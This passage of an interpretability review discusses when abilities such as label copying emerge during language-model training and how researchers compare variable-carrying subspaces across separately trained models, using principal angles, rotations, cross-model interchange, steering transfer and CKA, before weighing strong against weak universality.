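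The OLMo-2 checkpoints also suggest that these abilities appear in a particular order, but the evidence is limited. The 1B model copied repeated labels before it withheld unrepeated ones, but the 7B model already did both at the first checkpoint tested. Choosing a label by class appeared last, and only in the 7B model. The order is partly built into the task, because a model can't withhold a copy before it can make one. The 7B model's 67% accuracy at choosing by class was measured on only 30 prompts, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points.

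The two sizes differ in the effect of some heads as well as in speed. When the researchers switched off sixteen heads that detect repeated labels, the finished 1B model gave one of the prompt's labels on 73% of prompts with four different labels, up from 17%. This share also rose in the early 7B model, but it fell in the finished 7B and in Qwen. Heads with the same function can therefore have opposite effects in models of different sizes and at different points in one model's training.

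Pythia-1.4B is at chance on this task at all six checkpoints tested, so a mechanism that several models share can evidently be missing from another. This isn't clear evidence of a difference between families, because OLMo-2 1B, a model of similar size, never learns to choose a label by class either, even after 4 trillion tokens. Pythia 6.9B would be a fairer comparison with OLMo-2 7B, which can do the task by 630 billion tokens, although Pythia 6.9B was trained on less than half as many, only 300 billion.

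Training data can also determine whether a model develops part of a mechanism. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial version of the task. A gate, which is a signal that allows copying when a label has repeated, appeared in all four successful runs where copying an unrepeated label never gave the right answer. It was absent in all six runs where copying was always a good strategy.

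### Whether the text sets the timetable

The Pythia models may acquire abilities at similar times because they were all trained on the same text. Tigges and colleagues suggest this, citing a theory that models learn common patterns before rare ones. The similar timing would then reflect how often a pattern occurs in the text, and models trained on different text might acquire the same abilities at different times.

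In a wider comparison, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines how closely models' predictions follow n-gram probabilities. These come from counting how often a word follows a given sequence of n − 1 words in the training text. A 1-gram probability is the word's frequency, and a 5-gram probability uses the four preceding words.

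During training, every model's predictions correlate most strongly first with word frequency, then with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. The models include Pythia models from 14M to 12B, GPT-2 models trained on a different corpus, and Mamba and RWKV models, which aren't transformers. These phases therefore can't depend on the transformer's attention heads. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models give to words.

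However, the comparison between architectures covers only the beginning of training. Michaelov and colleagues trained those models for 4,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens in total. Pythia reaches the same total at step 1,000, about when its induction heads begin to emerge. The results show that different architectures go through similar phases before most of these circuits form, but they don't show whether the architectures later form the same circuits.

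Short word sequences also can't explain the fall in IOI accuracy. To predict the word after "John gave a drink to", a 5-gram model uses only "gave a drink to", which contains neither name. It would favour the more frequent name, and since the test uses each name in both roles, it would score 50%. To score 30%, a model has to use the earlier part of the sentence. Such a change in the relative probability of two unlikely names would barely affect a correlation over tens of thousands of ordinary words.

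Changing the training text is a more direct test. *Copying Before Suppression* trained small transformers on Wikipedia text in which IOI sentences replaced 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the training sequences. Without these sentences, the models never learned the task. With 5% or 15%, accuracy on new names fell below chance and then recovered, in all three training runs at each rate. With 30%, the models were already above chance at the first evaluation after training began. These rates are probably far higher than in natural text, but the results show that the frequency of a pattern can change the course of learning in models of the same size and architecture. Two families could therefore acquire the same variable at quite different token counts only because their training texts use it at different rates.

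## Comparing the subspaces of separately trained models directly

Two models could encode a variable at the same depth, in the same number of dimensions and from the same stage of training, but in incompatible ways. For example, one might represent the hours of the day as points on a line and the other as points on a circle. Separate searches could find the variable in both models without revealing this difference. A direct comparison measures the angles between the two subspaces or moves the contents of one into the other.

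### Why raw coordinates don't match

Nothing in training ties a particular coordinate to a particular meaning. Suppose we rotated everything a trained model's components write to the residual stream, and had every component undo the rotation before reading. Apart from complications with normalisation, the model would do the same computation and produce the same outputs, but a variable that used to lie along (1, 0) might now lie along the perpendicular direction (0, 1).

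Models also often differ in width and in the scale of their activations. The angle between a direction in Pythia 1B and one in Pythia 6.9B is undefined because the larger model's vectors have twice as many coordinates. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance per dimension among texts of the same class is about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

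### Principal angles and the chance level

Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces of the same space are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces, which gives r angles for two subspaces of rank r. If the columns of the matrices A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

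The floor and a wall of a room, for example, are two planes that meet in a line. They share the direction of that line, so the first angle is 0 degrees. The second is 90 degrees. The cosines are 1 and 0, and the mean squared cosine is 0.5.

Even unrelated subspaces overlap somewhat. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, r/d of any direction's squared length. The mean squared cosine averages this share over the directions of the other subspace, so its expected value is also r/d. This is 0.002 for r = 4 and d = 2,048, and 0.33 for r = 256 and d = 768. An overlap of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of a match in the first case but no evidence in the second.

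A comparison also needs a ceiling, because DAS may return a different subspace each time it is run. If the subspaces from two runs on the same model overlap by only 0.6, we can hardly expect an overlap of 0.9 between two different models.

### Matching subspaces with unmatched values

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, measured such angles in 20 one-layer transformers with a width of 128, trained from different starting weights. Each model learned arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around at 113 so that 100 + 20 gives 7, in two artificial languages that share no tokens. For each language, they averaged the model's final vectors for each of the 113 answers, then took the eight directions along which these averages vary most.

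They also removed subspaces to see whether the models used them. The table gives results for the models that learned only addition. The first row compares the two languages within a model, and the second row compares the same language in two separately trained models.

| Subspace compared or removed | Mean cosine | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Other language, same model | 0.944 | 0.989 |
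| Same language, separately trained model | 0.216 | 0.001 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.001 |

The chance level here is higher than r/d, which is 8/128 or 0.06, because the table averages the cosines without squaring them.

The low scores in the second row are weak evidence against universality, because Riemenschneider and Frank compared the separately trained models in raw coordinates, without a map between them. Two models that differed only by a rotation would probably have scored just as low. The models may be very similar, since addition in each one depended on a few wave-like patterns over the numbers. Keeping only five frequencies of these patterns fully preserved accuracy, and removing them reduced it by 0.992 on average.

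The study also shows that principal angles can miss differences within a shared subspace. The two languages in a model used almost the same subspace, but their vectors for the same answer were unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.015. This is possible because the numbers can be relabelled in one language without breaking addition. For example, replacing every number with its double turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. There are 12,656 such relabellings.

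Some models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, a task that rules out every relabelling. In those models, the average cosine between matching answers was 0.843, while the subspace overlap was 0.924, about the same as before. Principal angles can't distinguish these two cases, because a subspace stays the same however the values are arranged inside it. One way to distinguish them is to move a value from one network to another and check whether the receiving network decodes it correctly.

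### What a map adds and what it risks

To compare models with different coordinates, researchers first run the same texts through both and fit a map from one set of vectors to the other. The most restrictive common choice is orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation or reflection W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²

where each row of X and Y holds the two models' vectors for one text. Such a map preserves all lengths and angles, so it can correct for a different basis but can't rearrange the values of a variable. An affine map, which combines an unrestricted linear map with a constant offset, can also stretch, squash and connect spaces of different width.

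This extra freedom brings back the risk from the searches with reversible networks, where a flexible map performed the computation attributed to the model. Even a linear map is flexible enough to cause this problem when data are scarce. With 1,000 texts and vectors of 2,048 dimensions, it can normally send every source vector exactly to its partner, even if the pairs have been shuffled, so a good fit on those texts would not be evidence that the models represent them similarly.

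*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) guards against this. The researchers fit a rotation on directions for one set of concepts and test it on concepts whose words share no stem with those in the first set. They compare the result with the receiving model's own direction, a random direction and a rotation fitted on mismatched pairs. The mismatched rotation is especially useful because it shows how well the fitting procedure does when there is no real correspondence.

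### Moving facts from an English model into a German one

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rotation carries information that the receiving model can use. It used small transformers from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language with its own vocabulary and text. An audit of the main non-English training texts found at most 0.1% English.

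For each pair of models, the researchers collected about 5,000 translated sentence pairs, fitted a rotation at every layer on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. At the last layer, a sentence's rotated vector was closest to its translation's vector 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. An affine map reached 81.4% and a small neural network 80.9%, so extra flexibility didn't help on this task.

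The causal test used the same rotations on prompts such as "The capital of France is". The researchers ran the English model on a prompt about one country and the German model on a prompt about another. Then, from a chosen layer to the last, they replaced the German model's vectors at the country name with the rotated English ones. An intervention counted as a success if it made the capital of the English prompt's country more likely in the German model.

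Across five receiving languages, interventions with rotated English vectors succeeded 66% to 85% of the time. The ceiling was 76% to 98%, measured with vectors from the receiving model's own run on the other country. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English ones succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors did worse than the random ones. For German, the rotated vectors reached 85% against a ceiling of 98%, or about 73% of the possible gain over 50%.

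Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, but their measure is more lenient than that. An intervention that raises "Paris" from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as a success even if another city stays at 60%. They also chose whichever starting layer worked best for each language. A follow-up with a fixed starting layer is more convincing. In it, the rotation between English and German beat random vectors on all seven kinds of fact tested, and clearly on the four with the most data.

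This is good evidence that the two models' geometry matches well enough for one to use the other's information, but it doesn't show that they compute capitals in the same way. By the later layers, the English vector at "France" may already contain "Paris", so the German model might only have to read it out. Because the experiment replaced whole vectors, it also leaves open whether the country or its capital takes up a similar small subspace in both models.

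### Exchanging a subspace between networks

The interchange formula needs only a small change to work between two models. Let s be the source vector in one model and u the direction that carries the variable there. Let b be the base vector in the other model and v the corresponding direction. The intervention replaces b with

b + ((s·u) − (b·v))v

If s·u = 2.4 and b·v = −1.0, the intervention adds 3.4 along v. This sets the receiving model's value along v to 2.4 and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. The output changes correctly only if 2.4 means the same thing in both models.

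*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends this to larger subspaces by learning a rotation and a scale for each model. The training includes exchanges in both directions and within each model, and the score is the accuracy in the worst direction. Most of the experiments use networks that learned to count. Each network reads between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger token, and must produce one response token per item.

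Most of these networks are GRUs, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward. Two GRUs trained from different random seeds could exchange the information that controls their behaviour through as few as 4 of their 128 dimensions. Accuracy was comparable to that of DAS within a single GRU at the same ranks. Because both networks had learned the task almost perfectly from different starting weights, this is direct evidence that they encode the count in a similar way.

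Grant also compared the method with model stitching, which replaces one network's whole vector with a mapped version of the other's. Stitching was almost perfect even with a map of rank 2. Stitching is a weaker test because the map can use parts of the source vector that the source network ignores. The map also needs to produce only one workable vector for each behaviour, so its output doesn't have to be compatible with the receiving network's other contents.

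In other experiments, the subspaces didn't match. Grant trained additional GRUs to give the count modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a numerical variable in each of them, but exchanges between these networks and the ordinary counting networks worked less well than DAS did within each network. Searching each network separately would have shown the same kind of variable in all of them, but not the difference in encoding.

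Exchanges between GRUs and two-layer transformers also did poorly, even though both had learned the same counting task. The GRU carries the count forward in its state, while the transformer recomputes it from the earlier tokens at every step. Replacing the transformer's state at one token therefore doesn't change the count it uses later. The two models use different algorithms, but the transformer may still compute a count.

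The method has also had only limited testing on language models. Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be toxic or non-toxic, and found that information transferred better between toxic models than between toxic and non-toxic ones. But the copies started from the same weights, so they provide little evidence about models trained separately from scratch. Grant also notes that the method can't guarantee the removal of irrelevant activity, so the dormant pathways that cause problems for DAS may affect this method as well.

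### Carrying steering directions across

Another way to test a map is to carry over a steering vector, which pushes a model's activations in a fixed direction. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map should connect the activations of models with the same tokenizer and training data. They report that such maps can carry steering vectors from smaller to larger models. In one example, a vector from Gemma-2B makes the 9B model write about dogs.

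*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used the same two model sizes to transfer vectors that change the language of a response. The researchers built each vector from 100 pairs of sentences in English and another European language, taken from European Parliament proceedings, then mapped it from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. They compared the results with the larger model unsteered and steered with its own vector. The transferred vectors also made the larger model respond in the other language, although no prompt asked for that.

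The hypothesis of Bello and colleagues predicts success within one family. Sadeghi and Becker made the harder comparison across families, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at a relative depth of about 0.44. They fitted affine maps between the models on neutral text, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. The baseline was the receiving model's own direction.

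Directions for reading a concept transfer between models differently from directions for changing it. If M maps vectors from model A to model B, a steering vector δ becomes Mδ. A probe with weights w computes the score w·h from a vector h in model A. Using the probe on a vector h′ in model B requires a map N from B to A. The score is then w·(Nh′) = (Nᵀw)·h′, so the new weights are Nᵀw. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, but generally don't when it is affine.

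Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the accuracy above chance that the receiving model's own probe achieved. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. This pattern is only suggestive, because only three comparisons gave a clear classification under criteria fixed beforehand. If it holds, studies that only read variables out of models will overstate how similarly the models use them.

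Steering is also a looser test than an exchange. An exchange must supply the value that a particular sentence would have produced, but steering pushes every input the same way, so a transferred steering vector can work without carrying a variable.

### Why overall similarity is a different question

Other researchers compare entire representations without looking for a variable. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the texts that one model treats as similar are also similar in the other. If X and Y hold the two models' vectors after subtracting their means, the linear version is

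CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either model's vectors doesn't change the result, so no map is necessary.

*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) applied a version of CKA to six language models: Llama-3-8B, two Qwen3 models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Pythia-6.9B. Each model was given 5,000 sentences from film reviews. Radwan averaged the middle-layer vectors over the tokens of each sentence, kept the 200 directions of greatest variation and corrected the score for chance using shuffled sentences. The median score over the 15 pairs of models was 0.907, and the lowest was 0.834. The median between trained and randomly initialised models was only 0.041, so training is responsible for most of the similarity.

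A high CKA implies little about whether two models share a particular variable. Suppose each model has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The first coordinate encodes a sentence's topic in both models and is perfectly correlated between them. The second encodes grammatical number in one model and something unrelated in the other. CKA is 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999, although the models don't share a variable for number.

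Now suppose both models record number in the second coordinate, while their first coordinates are unrelated. CKA is 1²/(100² + 1²), or 0.0001, although swapping the value of number between the models would work perfectly. High overall similarity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a shared causal variable.

Real models may resemble the first case. Radwan finds that after another, stricter correction, the remaining similarity among the language models lies in a single dominant direction. Grant's GRUs and transformers also had fairly high CKA scores for their states, although exchanges between the networks failed. Evidence for the opposite case is weaker. Grant found successful exchanges despite low similarity for the networks' input embeddings. However, that similarity was scored on a measure related to CKA, not CKA itself, and much of the gap disappeared with a different type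 of correlation.

Radwan's individual scores don't follow model families either. The highest, 0.978, is between Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3-8B, while the score between the two Qwen3 models is only 0.927. In the reverse-dictionary task, by contrast, related models had their stable subspaces at similar relative depths, while the depths for Llama and Qwen differed widely.

### Which differences the similarity depends on

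Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, studied which properties of a sentence the agreement between models depends on. They compared 16 models, including BERT-style models, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another. They then altered a property of the sentences for only one of the two models. The correlation should fall if the agreement depends on that property.

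Most changes in meaning hardly reduced the agreement between the two models. It was almost as high when one model was given "The president advised the doctor" and the other was given "The doctor advised the president." Changes to clause structure and to the order of events also had little effect. For these sentences, the agreement seems to depend largely on shared vocabulary.

Logical scope was the exception, with the correlation falling from 0.43 to 0.18 for pairs such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle". The words in these pairs also differ, but the gap was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, which suggests that vocabulary is not the only cause.

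Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the agreement between models in general. In another experiment, scrambling the word order for one model lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing, which changed the words, lowered it only to 0.44. The models therefore agree partly on the meaning of ordinary sentences, but the measure is barely sensitive to who advised whom. A model needs that information to answer a question about the adviser, so who advised whom could well be a causal variable in all 16 models.

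The agreement is also much weaker among nearest neighbours, where Wu and Khosla found a correlation of about 0.10, compared with about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. This matters for subspace studies because the sentence pairs they use usually differ in a single word and so are likely to lie close together.

### Strong and weak universality

Strong universality is the claim that separately trained models hold the same variables, use them in the same algorithm and arrange them in matching geometry. A weak form claims only that models draw their variables from a common set, and each model may encode and use them in its own way. Barez and colleagues define weak universality more strictly, still requiring a shared algorithm.

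The table separates the three parts of the strong claim. The weak claim needs only the first.

| Comparison | Same variable | Matching geometry | Same algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemenschneider and Frank, separately trained models | Yes, sums modulo 113 | Untested without a map | Probably similar |
| Zhou and colleagues, monolingual models | Country or capital | Yes, approximately, after a rotation | Untested |
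| Grant, GRUs with the same task | Yes, the count | Yes, after learned rotations | Consistent with it |
| Grant, GRUs with different tasks | Yes, a number | Only partly | Untested |
| Grant, GRU and transformer | Possibly, the count | Exchange fails | No |
| Sadeghi and Becker, three families | Truthfulness and sentiment, at least readable | Partly | Untested |
| Radwan, six language models | Untested | Yes, overall | Untested |
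| Wu and Khosla, 16 language models | Untested | At long range more than at close range | Untested |

None of these results contradicts the weak claim, partly because it is so easy to satisfy. The strong claim fails for the GRU and the transformer, which give the same answers by different algorithms. It has more support when the architecture is the same, as with Grant's GRUs and the monolingual models. For large language models from different families, there is some evidence that their geometry matches, but these comparisons didn't test whether the models share an algorithm.

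None of the studies swaps the value of a single variable, held in a small subspace, between language models trained separately from scratch. Grammatical number would be a good first case, because researchers already have rank-1 directions for it in Pythia 1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B, which both have a width of 2,048. They could use neutral text to fit a rotation from Pythia's activations to Llama's, then measure the angle between the rotated Pythia direction and Llama's own. They could then try to switch Llama's verb between singular and plural by inserting the value from Pythia. A rotation fitted on mismatched texts would give the baseline, and swapping values within Llama would give the ceiling.
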